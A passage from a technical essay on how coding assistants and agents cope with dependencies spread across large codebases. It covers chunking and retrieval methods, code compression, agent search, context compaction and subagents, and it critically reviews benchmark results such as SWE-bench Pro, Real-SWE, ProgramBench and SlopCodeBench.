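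Neither this benchmark nor the project-scale test reports separate detection rates for local and cross-function flaws, and neither includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* comes closest, with an analysis of false alarms. Failure to follow data across functions, files or modules caused 19% of Claude Code's false alarms and none of Codex's nine. Claude Code, for example, reported a leak in a function whose caller cleans up after it. The same failure caused 36% of the false alarms from CodeQL, which has no attention mechanism.

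## Chunking, retrieval and compression

A coding assistant seldom gives its model a whole codebase. Long inputs are slow and expensive to process even when they fit, so the software usually selects a small part of the code first. A good selection addresses capacity, distance and distraction together, because the input is short and has the needed code close together with little else around it. The model still has to work out what that code does. Selection also adds the risk of omitting needed code. If it leaves out `config.py`, for example, even a model that reasons well cannot determine that `LIMIT` is 50.

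The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, has four steps:

1. Split every file into pieces, called chunks.
2. Index the chunks, which means storing them in a form that is quick to search.
3. Score each chunk against the task, such as a question or an unfinished function.
4. Fill the input with the highest-scoring chunks, up to a set number of tokens, and add the task.

### Where to cut

The simplest way to split a file is by length, for example every 40 lines, but this can break a dependency inside a function. Suppose `order.py` were longer and a cut fell in the middle of `place`. A model that received only the second half would get `return 2 * cap(n)` but not `n = n + 10`, and would answer 90. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap reduces the risk. With an overlap of 15 lines, any function of up to 15 lines is whole in at least one chunk.

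Splitting code at function boundaries keeps `place` whole, but `LIMIT = 50` is outside any function, as are the import lines that show where `cap` and `LIMIT` come from. An index that stores only functions omits these lines, so a search of it cannot return the value of `LIMIT`.

This turns out to matter in practice. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, compared four ways of splitting code across 864 combinations of models, search methods and settings. The models, with 6 to 9 billion parameters, had to fill in missing Python code. These are the average percentages of answers that matched the original exactly:

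| What the chunks contain | RepoEval, calls | RepoEval, lines | CrossCodeEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved code | 34.1 | 43.8 | 9.1 |
| Functions only | 42.3 | 51.3 | 24.2 |
| Class headers, fields and signatures | 45.9 | 54.8 | 27.7 |
| Syntax-based pieces of similar size | 45.9 | 56.5 | 28.2 |
| Fixed-size pieces with overlap | 46.2 | 56.9 | 28.4 |

Function chunks did worst with every search method and every model. Wu and colleagues say this is because these chunks omit code outside functions and are often so short that ten of them don't fill the allowed space. Their short length can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remained at smaller limits that the function chunks did fill.

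A model that only has to write a call to `cap` needs the function's name and arguments, but not the `min(n, LIMIT)` in its body. This may explain the surprising result in the third row, where the chunks leave out method bodies. An index like this would be of little use for working out what `place(45)` returns, so these results may not carry over to questions about what code does.

Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language*, found a much larger benefit from respecting the structure of code. Their system, HYDRA, indexes each function, class and module-level variable (such as `LIMIT = 50`) separately. They compared this index with chunks of 2,048 tokens, using the same word-matching search for both. The model had to write a whole function from its signature and description. With HYDRA's index, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's first attempts passed the tests 16.7% of the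 time on the DevEval benchmark, up from 8.5% with the chunks, and 20.8% on RepoExec, up from 14.0%.

Two differences help reconcile the studies. HYDRA keeps the constants that chunking by function discards. The fixed-size chunks it outperformed were more than twice as long as the largest that Wu and colleagues tried, so each one brought in more unrelated code.

### Matching words and matching vectors

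BM25, the standard method for scoring by word overlap, adds up a score for every word t in the query q that also appears in a chunk d:

```
BM25(q,d) = sum over t of  IDF(t) · f·(k + 1) / [f + k·(1 − b + b·|d|/avg)]
```

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |d| is the chunk's length and avg is the average chunk length. IDF is larger for words that few chunks contain, so `cap` counts for more than `return`. Le-Anh and colleagues set k to 1.5 and b to 0.75. In a chunk of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its IDF by 1, two by 1.43 and ten by 2.17. The factor never exceeds 2.5, which limits how much repeating one word can raise a chunk's score.

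Suppose the query is the text of `order.py`. `store.py` shares the word `cap` with it and scores well. `config.py` contains only `LIMIT` and `50`, neither of which is in `order.py`, so it scores zero. A second search using the text of `store.py` would find `config.py`, but also the test file that sets `LIMIT = 500`. Coding agents can repeat searches like this, while the basic pipeline searches once.

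Learned similarity replaces words with vectors. An encoder, which is a model trained for the purpose, turns the query and each chunk into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

```
similarity(q,d) = (q · d) / (|q| · |d|)
```

Here the bars denote a vector's length. This method can find `min(n, LIMIT)` from a question about restricting an order, a match that word overlap would miss. However, it made little difference to code completion on RepoEval, where replacing BM25 with any of three encoders changed the average score for a given chunking method by at most 1.11 points. Unfinished code already contains many of the names that its dependencies use, which may be why BM25's word matching does so well.

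### Code that looks alike and code that belongs together

*LongCodeZip* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples that show the weakness of both methods. In the first, a model has to write the function `get_email_by_id`. A similarity search finds `get_account_by_id`, which has a similar name and arguments and is a useful pattern to copy. In the second, the model has to write `train_model`, which takes its settings from the `Config` class. The search can easily miss `Config` because a class that lists settings doesn't look much like a function that trains a model.

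Similarity-based retrieval finds code that resembles the task, but code linked by a dependency often does different jobs and so looks different. For example, a function that places an order may depend on a line that sets a number, and the two need not look similar.

Le-Anh and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took functions from the two benchmarks and checked what share of the functions, classes and variables that each one uses was among the retrieved items. They compared BM25 and an encoder with a retriever that they had trained to recognise dependencies:

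| Retriever | Benchmark | Functions found (%) | Classes found (%) | Variables found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | RepoExec | 65 | 67 | 32 |
| BM25 | DevEval | 72 | 66 | 32 |
| Encoder | RepoExec | 70 | 52 | 38 |
| Encoder | DevEval | 76 | 52 | 35 |
| Trained on dependencies | RepoExec | 94 | 89 | 92 |
| Trained on dependencies | DevEval | 87 | 92 | 88 |

Similarity search missed about two thirds of the variables, the group that includes `LIMIT`. The trained retriever takes every item in the target function's file and in the files it imports, and estimates whether the function will use each one. It has to estimate because the function hasn't been written yet, so there are no names to look up. Its training data came from 2,864 public repositories. Judging by the reported precision and recall, the trained retriever also returned about a quarter more items than BM25, but that is too few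 to explain much of the gain.

The trained retriever improved dependency retrieval much more than it improved the generated code. On RepoExec, it raised the share of dependencies found from 54% to 92%, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success rate rose only from 20.8% to 22.0%. Combining the two retrievers raised the success rate to 23.3%, perhaps because similar functions show how to use the dependencies. On DevEval, the trained retriever raised the success rate from 16.7% to 16.8%, and using both raised it to 17.3%.

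The model's use of dependencies helps to explain this. Its code for RepoExec used 49.7% of the dependencies in the original function with BM25 and 52.2% with the trained retriever. So the model received nearly all of these dependencies but left about half of them unused. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since a function can be correct without using everything the original used. But most of the functions failed their tests, so the main obstacle for a model of this size was reasoning about the retrieved code, which better retrieval does not fix.

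### Following definitions and references

Structural retrieval starts from a piece of code and follows its links, using a call graph or the "go to definition" and "find references" commands of a language server, so it does not depend on resemblance. From `place`, "go to definition" leads to `cap`, and from there to `LIMIT = 50` in `config.py`. "Find references" goes the other way, from `cap` to everything that calls it, which a programmer needs before changing `cap`. Both commands work as well when the files are 400,000 tokens apart as when they are close together.

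*How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) argues that embeddings, the vectors used to measure learned similarity, cannot express such multi-hop relationships because they compare one chunk at a time. It also finds call and inheritance links more dependable than data flow. A tool can extract calls accurately even from incomplete code, while data-flow analysis often fails when a library is missing or the program won't build. However, call and inheritance links do not include `LIMIT`.

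Paipuru (2026), in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, compared structural and word-based retrieval on 30 tasks in a web application of about 3,500 lines. In one condition, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 worked alone. In another, it received a list of the ten files that BM25 ranked highest. In the third, it could use CodeCompass, a tool that lists every file that a given file imports, inherits from or creates objects from, along with the files that do the same to it. The scores are the average percentages of the necessary files that the agent opened or edited:

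| Condition | Files found by keyword | Files linked by imports | "Hidden" files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 90.0 | 79.7 | 76.2 |
| With BM25 list | 100.0 | 85.1 | 78.2 |
| With CodeCompass | 88.9 | 76.4 | 99.4 |

The agent did not use CodeCompass in any of the 30 trials behind the 76.4 in the middle column, so that figure is not evidence for or against the tool. The agent did use it in all 31 trials on the hidden files, shown in the last column, but Paipuru had improved the prompt before those trials, and the better prompt may account for part of the gain.

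A simple text search may also have been enough to find the hidden files. One task was to add a parameter to a class called `BaseRepository`, which also required a change to `database.py`. CodeCompass lists `database.py` as importing the file that defines `BaseRepository`, so searching the code for that exact name would probably have found it, even though Paipuru describes it as having no words in common with the task. The scores also count files opened, not correct changes. The experiment is decent evidence that BM25 gives low ranks to files that use a class, but weaker evidence that finding those files requires a graph.

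Structural retrieval can also miss the right definition when code uses dynamic dispatch. Looking up `store.cap` may return the version in `Store` even when the object is a `BulkStore`. A tool could avoid this by returning both versions, but the one that doesn't run would then act as a distractor.

Many links also lie outside the code. If the limit were stored in `settings.json` and the program read it with `settings["limit"]`, "go to definition" would lead only to the code that loads the file. If `cap` ran on another server and `place` reached it by sending a request to `/orders/cap`, the only visible link would be that address, which appears in both programs. A plain word search does better than a call graph here.

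The number of pieces can also grow quickly with each hop. If every function calls eight others, there are 8 functions one hop away, 64 at two hops and 512 at three. At 200 tokens each, those 584 functions come to about 117,000 tokens. In real code many of them would be the same few helpers, but following the links can still bring back the distraction that retrieval was supposed to remove. *LARGER* (2026) therefore uses word matching to choose starting points and follows links only in their immediate neighbourhood.

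Building the graph also takes time. *Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) notes that graphs add delay and use memory in large or frequently changing codebases. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) presents Dyretriever, which avoids mapping the whole repository. It uses a language model to choose which parts of a small graph to expand.

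Any index made in advance can go out of date. If someone raises `LIMIT` from 50 to 60 and the index still holds the old line, the model will use 50. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) tests this problem with retrieved code that contains a helper function's old signature, its current one, or both in either order. This problem can't occur when a tool reads the files afresh.

A retrieved piece can also be useless or harmful depending on what is retrieved with it, which scoring each piece separately can't detect. *RepoShapley* (2026) notes that some snippets help only in combination with others, and that relevant-looking ones can make the output worse if they contain a conflicting implementation. Retrieving `store.py` without `config.py` is an example of the first problem, and retrieving it with the test file instead of `config.py` is an example of the second.

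### Choosing code by how much it helps

LongCodeZip, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, is an attempt to choose code by its usefulness instead of its resemblance to the task. It measures usefulness with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between at each step. A lower figure means that the model finds the text easier to predict. The score of a piece of code c for an instruction q is

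```
score(c,q) = PPL(q) − PPL(q | c)
```

where the second term is the perplexity of the instruction when the code comes before it. If putting `Config` in front of the unfinished `train_model` lowers the perplexity from 8 to 5, `Config` scores 3.

The method first splits the input into functions and classes, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring ones, leaving a placeholder for each one it removes. It then splits the remaining functions into blocks, starting a new block wherever a line is much harder to predict than its neighbours. More important functions get a larger share of the tokens. Within each function, the method selects the combination of blocks with the highest total score that fits in that function's share, which is a knapsack problem.

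Shi and colleagues tested this on 500 Python completion tasks with inputs averaging about 9,300 tokens. LongCodeZip cut the input for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to less than a quarter, and the share of exact matches rose slightly, from 31.8% to 32.4%. Ranking the functions by similarity instead lowered that share to 25.2%, and ranking them at random lowered it to 11.5%. Leaving out the second stage lowered it by only 1.2 points, so most of the benefit comes from how the method scores whole functions. Compression took 2.6 seconds and reduced the time to write the answer from 15.7 seconds to 6.6.

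With Seed-Coder-8B on the same tasks, compression of 5.6 times slightly reduced the share of exact matches, from 40.2% to 37.4%. This result is the source of the abstract's claim of compression of up to 5.6 times without a loss of performance.

The score can also miss indirect dependencies. `LIMIT = 50` alone does almost nothing to make `place` easier to predict, because `place` depends on it only through `cap`, so LongCodeZip would probably discard it. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?*, give a real example from a Java project. The correct completion created a `SingleCellSelection` object, but LongCodeZip had removed that class's definition, and the model used a different class. They call this a break in dependency closure. A selection of code is closed if it includes everything that its pieces refer to, so `place` and `cap` form a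 closed selection only once `LIMIT` is added.

### Selected code against the whole input

If long inputs do as much harm as the common claim suggests, a model should do better with selected code than with everything. Shi and colleagues tested this with RepoQA, in which a model has to find a function from a description and reproduce it. The inputs averaged about 11,500 tokens. Retrieval used an encoder from 2022, with either fixed-size or function chunks. These are the percentages of functions reproduced closely enough:

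| Model | Whole input | Retrieval, fixed-size chunks | Retrieval, function chunks | LongCodeZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 38.3 | 55.5 | 42.3 | 75.3 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 69.0 | 61.7 | 46.7 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 86.0 | 67.5 | 54.3 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 73.0 | 52.5 | 88.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.7 | 73.8 | 55.0 | 88.9 |

The score of DeepSeek-Coder, a model from 2023, nearly doubled when LongCodeZip removed most of the input. The model evidently had trouble finding or copying the function among so much other code, which fits the distance and distraction explanations. For the three strongest models, compression changed the score by about one point in either direction. They had little trouble with the full input, so compression had little room to improve their accuracy, though it could reduce the cost of using them.

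Ordinary retrieval lowered those three models' scores by 15 to 19 points with fixed-size chunks and by 32 to 35 with function chunks, most likely because retrieval often missed the function they needed. At this length, leaving out needed code hurt a capable model much more than including extra code did. A newer encoder would probably miss fewer functions, and the balance might be different on inputs a hundred times longer.

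The chunking experiments had similar results. When Wu and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved code from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, accuracy rose for all four ways of splitting the code, by up to 4.2 points on RepoEval. The additional chunks ranked lower, so most were probably irrelevant, but occasionally one contained the necessary code. Raising the limit further seems to bring no more benefit, as *RepoReasoner* found little change between 10,000 and 30,000 retrieved tokens.

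There is a comparison at much greater lengths, but it is hard to trust. Zhong and colleagues list scores on LongCodeQA, the multiple-choice questions from LongCodeBench:

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32K tokens | 64K | 128K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 65.5 | 69.7 | 71.7 | – | – |
| With retrieval | 25.6 | 31.2 | 24.8 | 17.2 | 12.8 |

Retrieval scored 12.8%, well below the 25% or so expected from blind guessing among the four options. This suggests that the model declined to answer or that the scoring rejected its format. The table also lists 50 questions for the longest inputs, but no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives the unrounded score of 12.77%. The retrieval scores may therefore come from a different set of questions.

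An index can still work well for questions about whole repositories if the model can search it more than once. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026), an agent with an index it could search more than once answered 65.2% of questions correctly, compared with 46.2% for an agent that delegated keyword searches to a second agent.

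### Code as pictures

Zhong and colleagues tried to make the input smaller without choosing what to leave out. Their system, LongCodeOCR, renders the code as images and gives them to a model that can read images. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the two models they used, uses one token for each 32-by-32-pixel square, however much text the square contains. If the letters are small enough, the images take fewer tokens than the same code would as text.

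This method addresses capacity without leaving any code out, so `config.py` is always in the pictures. It doesn't reduce distraction, because all the irrelevant code is there too. It also introduces a risk of misreading. If the model misreads `LIMIT = 50` as `LIMIT = 60`, it gets `place(45)` wrong even though it followed every link.

In a code summarization test, LongCodeOCR scored 87.3 out of 100 and LongCodeZip scored 50.4, with both reducing the input by a factor of 1.7. However, LongCodeOCR used Qwen3-VL-8B to read images of the code, while LongCodeZip used Qwen3-8B to read text. The comparison didn't test Qwen3-VL-8B on plain text, so the gap may simply reflect that model's ability to write better summaries. Deleting lines at random scored 52.1, higher than both LongCodeZip and the complete text, which scored 47.6. Because random deletion improved the score, the test is weak evidence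 of how well either method preserves dependencies.

On LongCodeQA, LongCodeZip scored higher with inputs of 512,000 tokens (74.5% against 66.0%), while LongCodeOCR scored higher with inputs of a million (72.0% against 64.0%). Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that images gain the advantage as the input grows. But the two comparisons used only 47 and 50 questions, so each gap is four questions and could easily be chance.

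At a million tokens, Glyph, a model built for reading text in images, answered 70% of the questions correctly with the code compressed 12.2 times. Each of Glyph's image tokens covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. If a text token is about four characters, each square would have to hold about 49 characters, leaving a block of about four by four pixels for each one. Letters that small are barely legible. If this estimate is right, many of the questions need only a rough impression of the code, and a good score on them doesn't show that a model could follow `n` through `place`.

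Exact code completion is a stricter test. On inputs of more than 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B, reading the code as images, matched the original in one of 48 cases (2.1%), down from 13.5% on inputs under 8,000 tokens. Glyph matched it in seven of the 48 cases and LongCodeZip in four.

Images do have a large advantage in speed. LongCodeZip took about 4.3 hours to compress a million tokens, while producing the images took 70 seconds. LongCodeZip is slower because its scoring runs a language model over the code repeatedly, processing 222 million tokens in total.

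### Reading the pieces separately

Another way to leave nothing out is to have a model read every chunk in turn and then merge the partial answers. Each input is short, which addresses capacity and distance and greatly reduces distraction. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* attributes errors to three sources: dependence between chunks, confusion that grows with input length, and mistakes in merging the partial answers. Splitting reduces only the second, so it should help most with tasks where the model can handle each chunk independently.

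Counting the functions that call `cap` is such a task, since the readers can count separately and the last step only adds the counts. Working out the value of `place(45)` is harder to divide because nothing in `config.py` shows that the line `LIMIT = 50` matters. A reader given only that file may report that it contains nothing relevant, and the merging step then receives an account of `place` and `cap` with no value for the limit. Function summaries reduce this risk because they record the limit before anyone asks a question.

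## Coding agents at work on whole repositories

Coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, use the code they have just read to decide what to look for next. After reading `min(n, LIMIT)` in `store.py`, for example, an agent can search for the value of `LIMIT`. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. At each step, the model writes a command, such as a text search or a request to open a file. The surrounding software (the harness) runs the command and adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

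### Turning one long link into short ones

Suppose the three-file example is part of a repository of five million tokens, five times the size of a million-token window, and a user asks what `place(45)` returns. An agent might take these steps:

| Command | New text in the input | What the model can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Search for `def place` | the file name `order.py` | where to start |
| Open `order.py` | an import and the body of `place` | 45 becomes 55, and `cap` is in `store.py` |
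| Open `store.py` | an import and the body of `cap` | `cap` returns the smaller of 55 and `LIMIT`, which is in `config.py` |
| Open `config.py` | `LIMIT = 50` | `cap` returns 50, so `place` returns 100 |

The results total perhaps 150 tokens. The files may be two million tokens apart in the repository, but in the model's input each one comes right after the text that mentions it. As with retrieval, the model still has to draw every conclusion in the last column. If it stops at `order.py` and guesses what `cap` does from its name, it is no better off than a model that never received `store.py`.

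Searching can also fail. In a large repository, a search for `LIMIT` might return hundreds of matches. A search for `cap(` finds nothing if the program looks up the function at run time by a name stored in a settings file.

Edits are riskier than questions, because the agent also has to follow links backwards. Suppose the user wants `cap` to report whether it reduced the order, and the agent changes its last line to this:

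```python
    return min(n, LIMIT), n > LIMIT
```

`cap(55)` now returns the pair `(50, True)`. `place` still multiplies the result by 2, and multiplying a pair by 2 in Python repeats it, so `place(45)` returns `(50, True, 50, True)`. Python raises no error at that point. The agent should have searched for every caller of `cap` and updated it, but nothing in `store.py` shows that `cap` has callers. One search would have found `place`, so a mistake like this comes from not searching. A larger context window would help only if the agent had a reason to load `order.py`.

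### Running the program instead of tracing it

Often the agent doesn't need to trace dependencies itself, because it can run the code. A one-line script that imports `place` and runs `print(place(45))` outputs 100. The Python interpreter follows all four dependencies without error, and it also handles dynamic dispatch and aliasing. To find out which version of `cap` ran, the agent can print the type of the object. In TraceEval and similar tests, models must work out such things from the text alone, which agents at work seldom have to do.

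However, a run tests only the input it was given. `place(30)` raises 30 to 40, which is below the limit, and returns 80. If the agent deleted the limit by mistake, `place(30)` would still return 80, and a test that checked only this case would pass. A test that catches the mistake needs an order of more than 40, and its writer has to know that a limit exists. Running the code therefore saves the agent much of the work of following a link, but only some of the work of noticing it. Some programs are also hard to run because they need a live database, another company's server or a build that takes hours.

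### When the agent's own history gets long

Everything the tools print stays in the input, so a long job can recreate the problem that searching avoided. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls per task. That many calls would fill a million-token window at about 2,100 tokens each. The history also contains old versions of files. After the edit above, the input holds both the original `cap` and the new one, and the model has to use the later version. This resembles the tests in which a text repeatedly updates a value, which older models did badly on.

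The usual remedy is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the model summarises its work so far, and the harness replaces the history with the summary. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-6 Astra announcement that each compaction can drop details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. A summary such as "`place` doubles the capped quantity" leaves out the 50 and also the 10 that `place` adds first. The losses build up when later summaries draw on earlier ones. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each compaction has a 59% chance of surviving five.

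Losing a detail matters less when the agent can look it up again. If an agent detects that it needs the value of `LIMIT`, it can reopen `config.py`. But the reason an earlier fix failed may not be in any file, so an agent that has lost it may try the same fix again.

OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative in Codex with GPT-6 Astra. The model keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, so the harness doesn't have to repeatedly compress everything into a single summary. Earlier windows remain searchable, so the model can recover a requirement or test result that its notes omit. This should help when the notes indicate that a detail is missing, but it may help less with a detail like the limit if nothing in the notes suggests it existed.

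Models seem to differ in how well they use notes kept in files. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that access to such files improved the model's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. This result comes from the developer and is about a game rather than code.

A wrong note can be worse than a missing one. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, calls this context poisoning and gives an example from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. While playing an old *Pokémon* game in which a thirsty guard wants lemonade, Gemini spent many hours looking for tea, which the guard wants in a later remake. In code, if an agent copied a limit of 500 from the test file into its notes, the error could mislead every later step until something prompted the agent to open `config.py`.

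Subagents divide the reading instead of compressing it. Each is a separate run of the model with its own input. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of two arrangements, with a limit of a million tokens per agent. In one, five agents each saw the full task, worked on their own copies of the code and sent each other messages. In the other, a lead agent could start any number of subagents, which saw only the instructions it wrote for them and sent back a report when they finished.

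On ProgramBench, the team of five reached an average score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent took. The lead agent with subagents was slower than the team but had the highest final score of the three. Both arrangements were faster than the single agent but used more tokens. The results don't show how much of the final gain came from keeping each input small, since the extra agents also did extra work.

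Dividing the work among subagents can create new dependencies that the agents fail to track. One subagent might change `cap` to return a pair while another writes a new function that expects a number from it. Each change works in its own copy of the code, and the fault appears only when the agents combine them. The lead agent could prevent this with one line of instructions, but only if it knows about the dependency.

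### Repositories larger than the window

SWE-bench Pro tests whether agents can solve problems that require large changes to several files in actively maintained repositories. In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex had the top score, 56.4%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025). The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3% by June 2026, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and GPT-5.5 58.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% in September. The repositories are public, so models may have seen some of the code and solutions in training.

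According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 completed a migration across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. At ten tokens a line, the codebase is 500 million tokens long, enough to fill a one-million-token window 500 times. Anthropic gives no details of the migration or of how anyone checked it. Many migrations repeat a similar small change in thousands of places. A search can find each place, and a model can make the change there with little knowledge of the rest of the code. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the newer models helped the company's own engineers finish migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

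Even allowing for a company's bias toward its own product, results like these are incompatible with the strong form of the common claim that a limited window stops language models from handling dependencies in large codebases. The agents that found most of the known flaws in the project-scale security test are further evidence against it. But the model achieves these results together with search tools and an interpreter. If an agent finds `cap` with a text search and confirms the answer by running `place`, we learn little about whether the model could have connected the two across 400,000 tokens of input.

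FrontierSWE v2 has 34 harder tasks, including translating Quantum Espresso, a physics program, from Fortran to Rust. The translation has to preserve every dependency that affects the program's results. The strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on one task, and they can earn partial credit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists average scores of 69.9% for Fable 5.2, 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1, released two months before Fable 5.2, scored 56.3%.

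### Private code and vague instructions

Scores are much lower on private company code. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, September 2026) describes ten tasks from codebases that the lab licensed from companies. Each of eight agents attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 38.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, completed 16.2%.

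This is a very small test. Each agent made 80 attempts, so Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by only four successes, and solving one task every time adds ten points to an agent's score. Specific Labs also chose the companies and tasks. The ranking means little, but the low scores across all eight agents are harder to dismiss.

The one task that Specific Labs prints in full suggests why. The agent has to fix invoices that are going out without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some get a rate for each invoice from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt whatever the business does. The agent must also use the test or live version of the tax service depending on the account, and report a rejected address without stopping the invoice. It must put the right amounts on the invoice, file the sale once the customer has paid, and show both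 parties' VAT numbers on European invoices.

By this count, each of the nine requirements depends on something elsewhere in the code or in another service. An agent that met each requirement 90% of the time, independently, would meet all nine only 39% of the time, so an agent can handle most individual dependencies and still fail most attempts. The instructions are also deliberately brief, and an agent may fail because it misunderstood a business rule, so the low scores don't show that private code is harder to trace than public code.

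Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough idea of how much better long-context reading helps. MRCR, the test that hides eight identical requests in a long conversation, measures such reading fairly directly. These are the scores, all from OpenAI except for the last row, which comes from Specific Labs:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8 | 96.3 |
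| DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming tasks) | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| OpenAI's internal database migrations | 42.7 | 63.9 |
| Real-SWE | 16.2 | 33.8 |

GPT-6 Astra almost eliminated the errors on MRCR, but its score on DeepSWE barely improved. That score should have risen more if failing to find things in a long input were the main obstacle on DeepSWE. The other three scores rose by 18 to 21 points, which would fit the common claim, but the newer model is also better at mathematics and many other tasks unrelated to long inputs. Even with 96.3% on MRCR, it failed two thirds of its attempts on Real-SWE. MRCR is a lookup test, so these results don't show whether the model has trouble with longer chains of links.

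### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

In ProgramBench, which Anthropic presents as its long-context test for Fable 5.1, an agent must recreate a program without seeing its source code. Yang and colleagues built the benchmark from 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter and the video program FFmpeg. The agent gets the compiled program and its documentation. It can run the program as often as it likes, but it can't inspect the machine code or use the internet. It can write the replacement in any language. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, check whether the replacement behaves like the original.

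An agent that had to rebuild the ordering program in this way would never see `LIMIT`. It could infer a limit by trying a few orders and finding that 39 gives 98, 40 gives 100 and 41 still gives 100. So the test doesn't measure whether a model can follow links in code that someone else wrote. But the agent must still remember what it learned from hundreds of such trials and keep its own growing program consistent.

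When Yang and colleagues published the benchmark in May 2026, none of the nine models they tested passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Four months later, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the tests on average, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. These averages aren't comparable with the earlier figures because they give credit for partly working programs. Anthropic also removed the six-hour time limit and left out 34 programs whose originals passed less than 90% of their own tests.

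An average of 87.6% can hide a missing dependency. Suppose one test in eight places an order large enough to reach the limit. A replacement with no limit would pass the other seven and score 87.5%. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. Some dependencies aren't tested at all. The tests for the PHP interpreter run about 62% of the original's lines, roughly the same share as its developers' own tests, so a replacement could get much of the remaining behaviour wrong without lowering its score.

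Anthropic calls ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding because runs can fill the whole million-token window. But Anthropic doesn't report how scores change with the length of the run, and such a breakdown would need careful interpretation because harder programs probably lead to longer runs. The median original program has 8,635 lines, or about 86,000 tokens at ten tokens a line, which is less than a tenth of the window. When a run on a typical program fills the window, it therefore contains mainly the agent's own commands, their results and its drafts.

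### Agents that extend their own code

Most benchmarks stop after one change, while real programs go through thousands. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on writing a program and then extending it step by step, with 196 steps across 36 problems. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, then a new kind of search pattern, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. At each step the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier code but none of the earlier conversation, so it can learn about its past decisions only by reading the code.

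None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of the steps. Those tests include every test from earlier steps, so the results are unusually relevant to missed dependencies. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests for the newest requirements at 55 steps (28.1%), but only 29 of those also passed the earlier tests. At the other 26, the agent added the new feature correctly but something from an earlier step didn't work.

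Some of these cases presumably involve the same kind of mistake as the one with `cap`, where a change to one function breaks another that relies on it. Others may be old faults that the agent never repaired, since a test that fails at the second step can keep failing at every later step. Orlanski and colleagues don't separate the two, so 26 is an upper limit on the steps where breaking older code was the only thing that went wrong.

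The share of steps at which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Agents didn't keep the conversation from earlier steps, which rules out one common explanation, that they get worse because their history grows from step to step. But later requirements may simply be harder. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test agents on the same late step with a clean version of the earlier code, which would have shown how much of the decline came from the agents' own work. They cite another benchmark, EvoClaw, in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38% as agents built on their own code over many milestones.

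They also measured how the code itself changed. Their measure of structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

```
mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
```

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with each condition and loop. A function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines has a mass of 120. Ten functions, each with a complexity of 3 and 9 lines, have a combined mass of 90. A program made up of all eleven functions would have an erosion of 120/210, or 57%.

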